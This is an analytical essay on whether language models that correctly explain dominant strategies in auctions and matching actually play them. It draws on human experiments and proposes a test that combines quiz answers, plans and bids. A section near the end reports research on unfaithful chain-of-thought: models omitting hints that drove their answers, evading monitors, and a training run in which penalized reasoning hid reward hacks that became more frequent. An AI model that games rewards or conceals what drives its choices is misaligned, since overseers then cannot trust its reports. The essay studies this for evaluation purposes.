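Schmied and colleagues tested directly whether models repeat actions they have taken often. They took short records of random button presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times and asked for the next one. Gemma 2 2B chose the most frequent button in as many as 96% of cases, even though the record contained a better one. Gemma 2 27B did so in only 14%, and tended to pick the button that had given the best rewards. Repetition clearly causes errors in the smaller model, but it can't explain most of the larger model's errors. When the last press was repeated only a few times, reinforcement learning halved the 2B model's copying, from 70% to 35%, but copying remained common after many repetitions.

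There is also good causal evidence that an action's name affects whether a model chooses it. Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. The model still favoured A when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first, so the order of the options did not explain the preference. Stating the belief about the opponent in the prompt reduced the bias. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B instead, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly avoided this bias.

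The evidence that models' beliefs are only weakly linked to their actions is less conclusive, since failed steering may only mean that researchers steered in the wrong direction. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama's later layers, where the choice forms, still contained information about the opponent. This makes it unlikely that the model loses the information before then, but it doesn't show why the model fails to use it.

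Reinforcement learning improved play in the bandit games, which fits the idea that models trained on text instead of outcomes lack practice in acting. But Schmied and colleagues also trained a model to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB, without giving it any rewards. It matched UCB whether the examples included the calculations or only the choices. Since good examples also work, the lack of training on outcomes can't be the whole explanation.

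### What carries over to auctions

The effect of inserted text is probably the most relevant finding for auctions. If a sentence inserted into a model's reasoning can change its move, the amount written in a plan can plausibly determine the bid. That would explain why planned amounts and bids match so closely, and it would mean that the important error happens before the model writes the amount. Nobody has tested this by editing the plans in a second-price auction.

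The specific biases carry over less well to auctions. A preference for the letter A can't explain a bid of $31 on a value of $34, though a similar preference for one word could affect a clock auction, where the bidder chooses whether to stay or leave. Zhu and colleagues' auctions were independent, so the models had no record of earlier bids to copy. A bidder in a sealed second-price auction also has nothing to explore. GPT-4o's tendency to bid below value under every payment rule looks like a habit, but it can't come from repetition in the prompt. Failing to use beliefs about opponents can't explain the errors either, since the truthful bid doesn't depend on those beliefs.

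Reinforcement learning might help, but auctions provide a much weaker signal than the bandit games. For the earlier bidder with a value of $34, bidding $31 lowers average profit by only 12 cents, while the profit from a single auction has a standard deviation of about $8. It would take roughly 35,000 auctions with each bid for the difference to reach two standard errors. Comparing both bids against the same rivals would take far fewer auctions, and training on examples of truthful bids might too.

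In a second-price auction, a probe of a model's activations would probably find the right bid whether or not the model had worked out that it should bid its value, because the prompt already contains that value. A better test would use first-, second- and third-price auctions with the same values and check whether the decoded bid changed with the payment rule.

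## People who know or are told the dominant strategy and do not play it

People also depart from dominant strategies, and the model studies use human results as their benchmark. Unlike the auction studies of models, some of the human experiments both tested participants' understanding of a game and recorded how the same participants played it.

### How people come to overbid

The older language models mostly underbid in second-price auctions, whereas the people in Kagel and Levin's 1993 experiment mostly overbid. In a 1987 experiment by Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Levin, people kept making errors even though each played the same kind of auction 30 times. According to Li, the price equalled the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76% of the clock auctions but in at most 20% of the sealed ones. Several later experiments, including one by Li in 2017, confirmed the difference.

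A clock auction differs from a sealed one in several ways, so these results don't show which difference helps. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, summarize an experiment that separated these differences. They had 340 students bid in groups of four, under one of five sets of rules. In one of the new versions, bidders submitted sealed bids, then watched a clock rise and dropped out automatically at the price they had bid. The table shows how much each step from the sealed auction to the full clock auction contributed to reducing errors after the first three rounds.

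| Change to the auction | Share of the total improvement |
|---|---|
| Bidders watch a clock play out their sealed bids | About 50% |
| Bidders decide live whether to stay or leave | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Bidders also see when rivals leave | Almost 40% |

Only the second change makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, and it had the smallest effect. Live bidding helped in the first round, when bids missed the bidder's value by €6 to €10 on average under the two live versions and by €12 to €15 under the three sealed ones. But by the second round, bids in the sealed versions with a clock were as accurate as the live bids had been in the first. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people don't look for a dominant strategy and have to discover it from feedback.

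The same data suggest that people and models differ less than they appear to. In the first few rounds, participants underbid heavily under all five sets of rules. Overbidding developed later, almost only in the plain sealed auction, where around 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1. The models in Zhu and colleagues' auctions had no earlier results to learn from, so it is fairer to compare them with people in their first round, who also bid too little. The lack of earlier results also means that such learning can't explain why those models did better with a clock.

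Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, offers another reason why watching a clock might help. A bidder with a value of $34 who compares bids of $34 and $50 has to think about many possible rival bids. Comparing $34 with $35 is easier, because the two bids give different results only if the highest rival bid is about $34 to $35, and winning then loses money. Comparing $33 with $34 is just as easy and favors $34. A bidder who keeps moving to the better of two neighboring bids will reach $34 from any starting point. A clock passes through the bids one by one, which may draw attention to these comparisons even when the bidder can no longer act. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from ordinary learning by feedback, and plans a new experiment.

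### Misreporting after official advice

The American residency match's website tells applicants the dominant strategy, which is to rank jobs in their true order, and medical schools give advice too. The current procedure isn't perfectly strategy-proof because it makes an exception for couples, but simulations suggest that fewer than ten of more than 20,000 applicants a year could gain by misreporting.

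Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed students at 23 medical schools between submitting their rankings for the 2012 match and learning the results. Of the 561 students in the analysis, 17% said that their list was not the exact order of their true preferences. Li cites this figure as evidence that participants don't always see that honesty is in their interest, but it probably overstates how many don't. Only 5% said they had ranked strategically, and two people said they had made a mistake. The remaining 11% gave other reasons, often a partner, family or location. Many of them may have taken "true preferences" to mean only their professional ones, in which case their lists were truthful in the economist's sense.

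Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, avoided this ambiguity by assigning the preferences. Days after the 2017 deadline, 1,714 medical students ranked five imaginary residency programs, each worth a gift card of a stated amount. The researchers told them that the match's algorithm would assign the places. The best strategy was to list the programs from the most to the least valuable card, but 23% of the students did not. The stakes were far lower than in the real match, so some of the errors may come from carelessness. But misreporting was more common among students with lower scores on a reasoning test, which suggests that some of them misunderstood the incentives.

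In *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied admissions to graduate psychology programs in Israel, where applicants could rank the same program with and without funding as separate options. Some ranked the unfunded place above the funded one, which is hard to explain as anything but a mistake because the funding was worth thousands of euros.

None of these studies establishes that the people who misreported had understood the advice. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) surveyed third-year students at one medical school, and 88 of 140 said that how competitive they thought they were would have at least a moderate influence on how they ranked programs. These students had not yet been through the match, but their answers suggest that many would start with the wrong idea of how it works.

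### Understanding and play in the same people

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested understanding directly. Their 542 participants, about half of them at Cornell University and half online, each competed with three computerized players for four prizes worth different amounts of money. Everyone played ten paid rounds of deferred acceptance, but each person first received one of five descriptions of it, with training:

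- *The rules*: how deferred acceptance works, step by step.
- *The rules as a menu*: how to calculate which prizes a participant can obtain, given everyone else's rankings, followed by the statement that they receive the obtainable prize they ranked highest.
- *The menu only*: the same statement, without the calculation.
- *A textbook definition*: the prize you receive is always at least as high on your submitted list as any prize another list would have got you.
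- *Almost nothing*: the procedure tries to give people prizes they ranked highly.

The "menu only" description makes the dominant strategy fairly easy to see. Your ranking can't change which prizes are obtainable, only which of them you get, so you do best by ranking them in order of preference. But none of the descriptions included advice on how to rank the prizes.

After the ten rounds, everyone took the same paid test of 18 questions. Thirteen were abstract, such as whether a different ranking could have won a particular prize. Five were practical, such as whether a person who wants to earn as much as possible sometimes has to rank the most valuable prize second.

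| Description | Average test score | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | 56% | 56% |
| The rules as a menu | 58% | 50% |
| The menu only | 71% | 59% |
| A textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |

Learning the rules did little to help participants understand the incentives. After training on the ordinary rules, 76% of participants could work out a full allocation correctly on their first attempt. Yet they scored about the same on the test as people who had learned almost nothing about the procedure. The menu-only description raised the average score by 15 percentage points over the ordinary rules, but it raised the share of truthful rankings by only three points.

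Behaviour changed only modestly, mainly because most participants still didn't understand the incentives well, so the averages overstate the gap between knowing and doing. Truthful play did not rise steadily with the test score. Participants who scored below 75% ranked truthfully in 46% of rounds on average, and those who scored above it did so in 83%. The menu-only description brought 43% of participants above that threshold, compared with 5% of those who learned almost nothing. If people above and below the threshold behaved the same way under every description, the menu group would rank truthfully in about 62% of rounds and the other group in about 48%. The actual figures were 59% and 48%.

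Participants mostly went wrong between the abstract questions and the practical ones. More than half of the menu-only group got at least 12 of the 13 abstract questions right, but most of the group did badly on the practical questions. Participants tended to get the practical questions either all right or all wrong. Among those who had learned the ordinary rules, more than half got all five wrong, as they would if they believed they had to rank strategically to earn the most. Practical scores also predicted play much better than abstract scores did. A person who can reason about what other rankings would have won may therefore still draw the wrong conclusion about what to submit, and then act consistently with it.

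Some people seemed to understand and still misreported. In the menu-only group, 43% of participants scored above 75% on the test, but only 32% both did so and ranked truthfully in more than 75% of rounds. About a quarter of these high scorers therefore misreported in at least three of the ten rounds. That is only about a dozen people, and because the test came after the game, some of them may have worked out the answer while playing or taking the test. People may also have given answers that fitted how they had already played, which makes the overall link between understanding and play harder to interpret. Gonczarowski and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, although the pattern appeared in both of their samples.

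### Advice without an explanation

Other experimenters told participants what to do. Gonczarowski and colleagues review several such experiments on matching procedures and second-price auctions, and report that advice generally makes truthful play more common but not universal. In one auction experiment, Masuda and colleagues told bidders that the advice might or might not be true and that they could ignore it, to make them less likely to follow it just to please the experimenter.

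Advice can work better than an explanation. Rees-Jones describes an experiment by Guillen and Hakimov on top trading cycles, in which advice without explanation produced substantially more truthful rankings than a detailed account of how the procedure worked. But bad advice also spreads. In an experiment by Ding and Schotter, participants passed advice to those who played after them, and truthful reporting became less common over time.

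A person who follows advice may not know why it is right, so truthful play after advice is weak evidence of understanding. Misreporting is equally ambiguous, because the person may have understood the advice but not believed it.

### Beliefs that do not match actions

Economists have also found mismatches between people's stated beliefs and their play in games where the best action depends on what the opponent does. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), participants played 14 games with three actions per player and stated how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was. In almost half of the games, they didn't choose the action that was best given their stated beliefs. Those beliefs also reflected deeper strategic thinking than their actions did.

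*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists results from seven such studies. The share of actions that fitted people's stated beliefs ranged from 52% in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's (2008) games to 89% in one study of games with two actions. Random choices would fit the beliefs about 33% of the time with three actions and 50% with two, so the number of options explains part of this range. People in the 2008 study were somewhat more consistent, at 59%, when they stated their beliefs before acting.

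Wolff and Folli's explanation is that people don't have a single fixed belief. A football fan may put the home team's chances at 60% during a conversation and at 33% on the way home, without learning anything new. If people draw a new estimate from a range each time they need one, they may act on one estimate and report another. In one of their experiments, participants often gave different probabilities when asked the same question again after seven seconds.

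Estimates of rivals' bids don't matter in a second-price auction, but a similar process could affect how people understand the rules. Someone who is unsure whether their bid affects the price they pay might answer a quiz as if it doesn't, then bid as if it does. Many of Gonczarowski and colleagues' participants ranked truthfully in some rounds but not in others, which is consistent with this explanation but also with carelessness or experimenting.

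### Distrust and disappointment

The best-supported explanation of misreporting is that participants don't see why truthful reporting is the best strategy, but there are two other serious explanations, and one is distrust. The residency match and Google each once said their rules rewarded truthfulness when the rules did not, so participants have some reason to doubt such claims. Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked students whether they trusted the residency programs to rank applicants by quality, other students to rank truthfully, and the organizers to run the algorithm honestly. Trust in the programs was among the factors linked to misreporting.

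A student who misreports because of doubts about other participants has misunderstood the procedure. An informed person would have a reason to misreport only if they had doubts about the organizers or the rules the organizers really use.

The other rival explanation is that some people who misreport are not making a mistake. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022) proposed that people compare what they get with what they expected, and that a disappointment hurts more than an equally large pleasant surprise feels good. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) develops the same idea for school admissions. Ranking an unlikely favourite first makes a student begin to hope for it, so the student can rank a safer school first to avoid the probable disappointment.

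A simplified example shows when this makes sense. Suppose a student values school A at 10 and school B at 8, has a 10% chance of a place at A, and is certain of a place at B. Ranking A first gives an expected value of 8.2, while ranking B first gives 8. But ranking A first also creates expectations. There is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of ending up at B when the comparison is with A, and an equal chance of the reverse. If Λ is the extra weight that the student gives to losses over gains, p is the chance of a place at A and d is the difference in value between the schools, then

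advantage of ranking A first = pd − Λp(1 − p)d = pd × [1 − Λ(1 − p)]

Here the advantage is 0.2 − 0.18Λ, which is negative if Λ exceeds about 1.11. Such a student prefers a guaranteed B to a chance of something better with B as the fallback, even though the guaranteed B is worse by any ordinary standard. For people with these preferences, deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof.

Under the formula, disappointment can't be the reason when p is 1, because ranking A first is then always better, however much the student dislikes losses. In Gonczarowski and colleagues' experiment, a participant with the highest priority for a prize was certain to receive it by ranking it first. Yet participants with the highest priority for their most valuable prize ranked something else first 34% of the time, not much less than the 40% in all rounds. The figures varied little between descriptions, so even people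 who had learned the rules made this mistake.

The practical questions also help separate the explanations, because they asked how to earn the most money, not how to feel best. A participant who was only trying to avoid disappointment could answer them correctly and still misreport. That might describe some of the dozen or so people in the menu-only group who understood and misreported, but not the much larger number who gave wrong answers about how to earn the most. Before submitting their ranking, half of the students in Rees-Jones and Skowronek's task had to name the program where they expected to match, which should have made disappointment more prominent. The researchers don't include this reminder among the predictors of misreporting they highlight, though it may have been too weak to matter.

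### Which explanations could apply to a model

A language model could also fail to see why a strategy is dominant. This explanation fits the older models' written plans, which seldom gave any reason for bidding truthfully. The remedies may differ between people and models. A menu description helped people understand deferred acceptance, but one of the second-price auction led Claude Sonnet 5 to treat it as a first-price auction.

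Distrust of the seller could in principle explain underbidding, but not overbidding. If a model with a value of $34 suspected that the seller would invent a rival bid of $33.99, it would expect to pay almost its full value, so it would have good reason to bid less. Distrust would also explain why GPT-4o bid about the same amount under three different payment rules, but its plans suggest the simpler reason that it expected a lower bid to increase its profit from winning. Researchers could test for distrust by adding a guarantee that all bids are real and checking whether models then bid closer to their values.

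A person who gives up some money to avoid disappointment may be choosing well, because experimenters can pay people according to their earnings but can't stop them from caring about other things. A model told to maximize profit has been given its goal, so avoiding disappointment can't justify a wrong bid. The model might still bid wrongly because it learned from text to imitate how disappointed or cautious people write and bid, but that would only explain the error.

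## What a correct explanation can show about strategic competence

Some models and people explain a dominant strategy correctly and then don't play it, while others play it without being able to explain it. Whether a correct explanation is evidence of competence depends partly on what competence is. Linguists, philosophers and economists define it differently, and they would disagree about the competence of a model that proves truthful bidding is best and then bids $31 when its value for the item is $34.

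### Knowledge that performance can hide

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, how they use it on a given occasion. Distraction and limited memory affect only performance. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but most listeners can't follow it. With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died.

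The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in 2020, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He argued that people and machines may score differently because experimenters gave them the task in different ways. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* pairs this argument with Hu and Frank's finding that the incidental demands of a task can mask a language model's abilities.

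On this view, a model that bids $31 may still know the dominant strategy. But any failure could be attributed to performance rather than competence, so a defender of the view has to identify what kept the model from using its knowledge, remove it, and show that the bids improve.

The clock auction may not be such a demonstration, even though Gemma 3 27B underbid by only about $0.30 on average in that version, compared with $5.27 in the sealed auctions that Zhu and colleagues ran. The clock also removes the need to compare bids across everything the rivals might do, which is the hard part of the problem. It may therefore have made the problem easier rather than helped the model apply what it already understood.

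### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle denied that skill consists of knowing facts. In his 1945 lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*, he imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorizes them all, recites them on request and still plays badly. Ryle also argued that the view he rejected leads to a regress. If playing well required consulting a maxim first, the player would have to choose the maxim well, which would require another maxim, and so on.

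Ryle thought of know-how as a disposition to do well in varied circumstances, and contrasted it with habit, in which each performance copies the last. GPT-4o underbid under three different payment rules, which fits his description of habit. A model that always bid its value, even in a first-price auction, would also fit it.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. A cyclist knows that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride. Someone watching her might know that the same way would work for them, but the cyclist thinks of it in a practical way tied to doing it. They answered the regress by pointing out that people can act on facts without consulting them first, as when they turn a doorknob.

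The two sides disagree little about the $31 bid, since neither accepts reciting the strategy as enough for know-how. Ryle would say the model lacks know-how, while Stanley and Williamson would say it may know the relevant fact but not in the practical way. Stanley and Williamson do allow know-how without ability, since a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play the piano. But it's hard to see what would correspond to the lost arms in a model, which can write "34" as easily as "31". Their account also gives no way to tell whether a model has the practical kind of knowledge except by looking at what it bids.

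### Choices as the only evidence

Many economists would ignore the explanation. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman pointed out that one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he calculates the angles, although he doesn't and may not know why his shots work. By this standard, strategic competence is whatever produces good choices. Auction experiments suit this approach because experimenters can check each bid against the value they assigned.

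A model can make good choices without analyzing the rules. One that always bids its value would play every second-price auction perfectly and earn nothing in any first-price auction. Similarly, the models that Ferraz and colleagues tested could choose dominant actions by comparing average payoffs. Choices are convincing evidence of competence only if the evaluator varies the situation enough to distinguish such shortcuts from an analysis of the rules. Explanations can also show where an error began. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's plans showed that it had mistaken a second-price auction for a first-price one.

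So the strict version of this position goes too far, but it is right about which evidence should settle a disagreement. An explanation is useful to the extent that it predicts choices nobody has observed yet, and that can be expressed as a probability.

### The likelihood ratio of a correct explanation

Call a model competent if it nearly always makes the best bid, whatever its value, the wording of the rules and the payment rule. The likelihood ratio compares how often competent and incompetent models explain the strategy correctly:

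likelihood ratio = P(correct explanation | competent) / P(correct explanation | not competent)

By Bayes' rule, an evaluator who sees a correct explanation should multiply the odds of competence by this number:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means that the explanation is not evidence for or against competence, however impressive it sounds. The percentages in the table below are invented for illustration and are based on an evaluator who initially gives competence a 50% chance.

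| Observation | If competent | If not competent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of competence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct quiz answer | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Wrong quiz answer | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Correct argument in a plan | 60% | 3% | 20 | 95% |
| No correct argument in a plan | 40% | 97% | 0.41 | 29% |

With these numbers, a correct quiz answer raises the estimate by only four percentage points, even though 95% of competent models give it, because most incompetent models give it too. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about potemkin understanding is, in effect, that the percentage in the third column is much higher for models than for people. A wrong answer is more informative and lowers the estimate by 30 points.

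Asking the same question again adds almost no evidence if a model has memorized the textbook sentence, because it will repeat that sentence each time. If five correct answers were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.19 to the fifth power, or about 2.4, and the probability of competence would rise to 70%. A harder question provides stronger evidence. If 80% of competent models and 10% of the others could say what to bid when the winner pays the third-highest bid, one correct answer would have a ratio of 8 and raise the probability to 89%.

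The probability of competence also depends on the starting estimate. If only one model in ten were competent, the same correct argument in a plan would raise it to 69%, not 95%.

### How the ratio varies with the model and the prompt

No published study allows a proper estimate of the ratio for quiz answers. The potemkin experiment gave models the application tasks only after a correct definition, so it didn't measure how well they do after a wrong one.

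Zhu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each plan gave a reason why truthful bidding is safe. It found one in 45% of plans by the four newer models and 2.7% of plans by the four older ones. The newer models bid almost perfectly under the ordinary wording, and the older ones did not. If we count the newer models as competent and the older ones as not competent, the judge found such a reason roughly 17 times as often in the competent models' plans.

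Applying that figure to a single model would be misleading. Each group contains only four models, and the groups differ in many ways besides bidding skill. Claude Sonnet 5's plans gave such a reason more often than any other model's, yet it had the largest errors among the newer models when the payment rule was reworded.

The next table helps show whether, within one model, a plan with an argument predicts a better bid than a plan without one. It gives the average distance between bid and value for plans that Zhu and colleagues' program labelled as formal arguments and for all other plans.

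| Model | With a formal argument | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $1.59 | $2.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $3.68 | $1.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.20 | $0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1.55 | $0.00 |
| GPT-5 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.00 | $0.00 |

Two models bid better when their plans included a formal argument, and two others bid worse. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid correctly every time, with or without one. The rows for the two older models are unreliable because only about 25 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's plans and 40 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were labeled as including a formal argument.

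All of Claude Sonnet 5's error in the table comes from plans in which it derived a strategy for the wrong auction. A reader who checked each argument against the rules would have discarded those plans, and every remaining argument would have been accompanied by an exact bid. An evaluator therefore has to grade whether an explanation is correct for this auction, because an incorrect one can still use technical vocabulary.

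The wording of the prompt affects the ratio in another way. A model has to recognize that an argument applies to raise it unprompted, but not to answer a quiz question about it. For the same reason, repeating words from the prompt is poor evidence of competence. One of the altered prompts in Zhu and colleagues' auctions told the models to consider the worst case. It raised the share of plans that did so from 2% to 43% but did not detectably improve bids. Under that prompt, plans that discussed the worst case were no more accurate than those that didn't.

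### Competence behind a poor explanation

An evaluator can also make the reverse mistake and infer incompetence from a missing or clumsy explanation. All of GPT-5's bids were correct, but the judge found that 46% of its plans gave no reason why truthful bidding is safe, so an evaluator who required a reason would have wrongly failed those plans. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share without a reason was 74%.

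Suppose that incompetent models leave out the reason 97% of the time. If a competent model gives the reason as often as GPT-5, a missing reason has a likelihood ratio of 0.46/0.97, or about 0.47. If it gives the reason as rarely as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ratio is 0.76, and a 50% estimate that the model is competent falls only to 43%. A short plan is meant for stating a bid, so a missing reason is only weak evidence of incompetence.

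Experiments on activations also show that models leave information out of what they say. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested five set-ups of small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems of two to four steps. The researchers replaced the model's own answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten. Given one corrupted and one clean conversation, a linear probe applied to the activations ranked the corrupted one as more likely to contain an error over 98% of the time.

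The models' statements were far less informative. When asked to rate their confidence, they almost always chose the highest or lowest rating, and they were wrong about equally often with either. Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying.

"Knowing" may be too strong a word, because the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The models' activations contained information about the error, but there was no clear sign that the models could use it. Sobotka and colleagues, whose probes were mostly more accurate than the models' own reports about their opponents, conclude more cautiously that judging models by their explanations can make them look either better or worse than they are.

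### Why written reasoning may leave out the cause of a choice

A language model produces each word through internal calculations, and its written reasoning is part of the output. Information in the prompt can affect the model's final choice without appearing in that reasoning. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

Two studies from 2023 established the main methods for testing whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. In one of them, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, for instance by arranging worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers checked mentioned the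 bias.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the answer changed. On some tasks it often did. On others it hardly ever did, which suggests that the model would have given the same answer to those tasks without the reasoning. Larger models depended less on their written reasoning on most tasks.

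Models trained to reason at length can also leave out what determined their answers. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. However, a model can follow a hint without writing out any steps. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when the task is hard enough to require written steps. Bidding one's value in a second-price auction does not require them, because a model can copy the value from the prompt and write any argument beside it.

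Training can make the text even less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

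Suppose the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks. Then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen by about a tenth. Someone who counted the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The same thing could happen if developers penalized plans that mention bidding below value. The model might write fewer such plans but bid low just as often, and a plan that endorsed truthful bidding would then be weaker evidence of how the model will bid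 than it was before training.

Some models may also do less of their reasoning in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reproduces a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

A correct explanation can be evidence of competence even if it misdescribes how the model reasoned. The likelihood ratio depends on how often correct explanations and good choices occur together, whatever the reason. But an evaluator who doesn't know the reason can't be confident that the pattern will hold after new training or when the rules are described differently.

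### One correct answer and reliable correctness

A single correct bid has a similar limitation, since it shows that a model can find the right bid but not how reliably it does so. If a model bids correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one correct bid in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of bidding correctly every time is pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and four attempts, these chances are 99.99% and 66%.

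*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both best-case and every-time performance on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got 85.8% of families right on every try and every variant. Across all 18 models, the best-case score exceeded the every-time score by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

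A model must give 16 correct answers to pass a family, since it tries each of the four variants four times. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would pass 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families. The actual pass rate of nearly 86% suggests that errors cluster, with a model answering reliably on most families and failing repeatedly on a few. Average accuracy doesn't show these clusters, and repeating a single question can miss them.

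These rates don't carry over to auctions, because about 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception and Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. But Claude Sonnet 5's errors in sealed auctions clustered in much the same way. They were concentrated under the menu wording, so running more auctions with the ordinary wording would not have revealed the problem.

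### A test that combines quiz, plan and choice

To find out how much a model's explanation shows about its strategic competence, an evaluator would have to collect quiz answers about the best bid, bids made with a written plan, and bids made without one, all from the same model in separate conversations. Comparing the two sets of bids would show whether writing a plan changes the bid.

The evaluator would then repeat all of this under several descriptions of the same rules. One could use the standard phrase "second-highest bid", another could use the menu wording, and a third could avoid auction vocabulary. Each should explain how the winner's earnings are calculated, so that the versions differ only in wording.

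The payment rule also has to change, or a model that simply copies its value as its bid will look competent. First- and third-price auctions would work, but the best bid in them depends on the rivals, so the instructions would have to specify how the rivals bid. A simpler change is to add a fee or rebate to the second-price auction, which still leaves a dominant strategy but makes it different from bidding the value. If the winner pays the second-highest bid plus a $5 fee, winning is profitable only when the highest rival bid is more than $5 below the bidder's value, so the dominant strategy is to bid $5 less than the value. If the winner instead gets $5 back, the dominant strategy is to bid $5 more than the value. The table shows the bids that different strategies would produce at a value of $34.

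| Way of bidding | Second-price auction | With a $5 fee for the winner | With $5 back for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | $34 | $29 | $39 |
| Copying the value | $34 | $34 | $34 |
| Always shading by $3 | $31 | $31 | $31 |
| First-price formula for three bidders | $22.67 | $22.67 | $22.67 |

Only a model that responds to the payment rule can get all three right. Asking the same three questions in the quiz would separate models that can work out the answer from those that recall the famous answer.

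Three wordings and three payment rules make nine conditions. Testing thirty values five times each would give 150 bids per condition. If all 150 were correct and independent, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 3/150, or 2%. But models often repeat themselves almost word for word when given the same value again. In the worst case, the 150 bids provide no more information than 30 independent ones, and the limit rises to 10%. Adding values would therefore help more than adding attempts. The evaluator should also report the worst condition alongside the average, because a model that is always right under two wordings and always wrong under the third would average 67%, which doesn't describe its behaviour under any of them.

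Comparing a model's quiz answers, plans and bids would show where a failure lies. A model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it if it answers the fee question correctly in the quiz and then plans and bids its full value in the auction. If it plans to bid $29 but bids $34, the failure comes after the plan. A model that gets the quiz, the plan and the bid all wrong probably never worked out the strategy. Correct bids in all nine conditions would be strong evidence of competence, even if the plans contained no argument.

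With results from many models, evaluators could also replace the invented percentages in the likelihood-ratio table with measured ones. They would count how often models explain the strategy correctly, separately for those that pass the bidding test and those that fail it. They would have to keep measuring, because the old ratio may no longer apply once developers train models on this test or reward them for good explanations.
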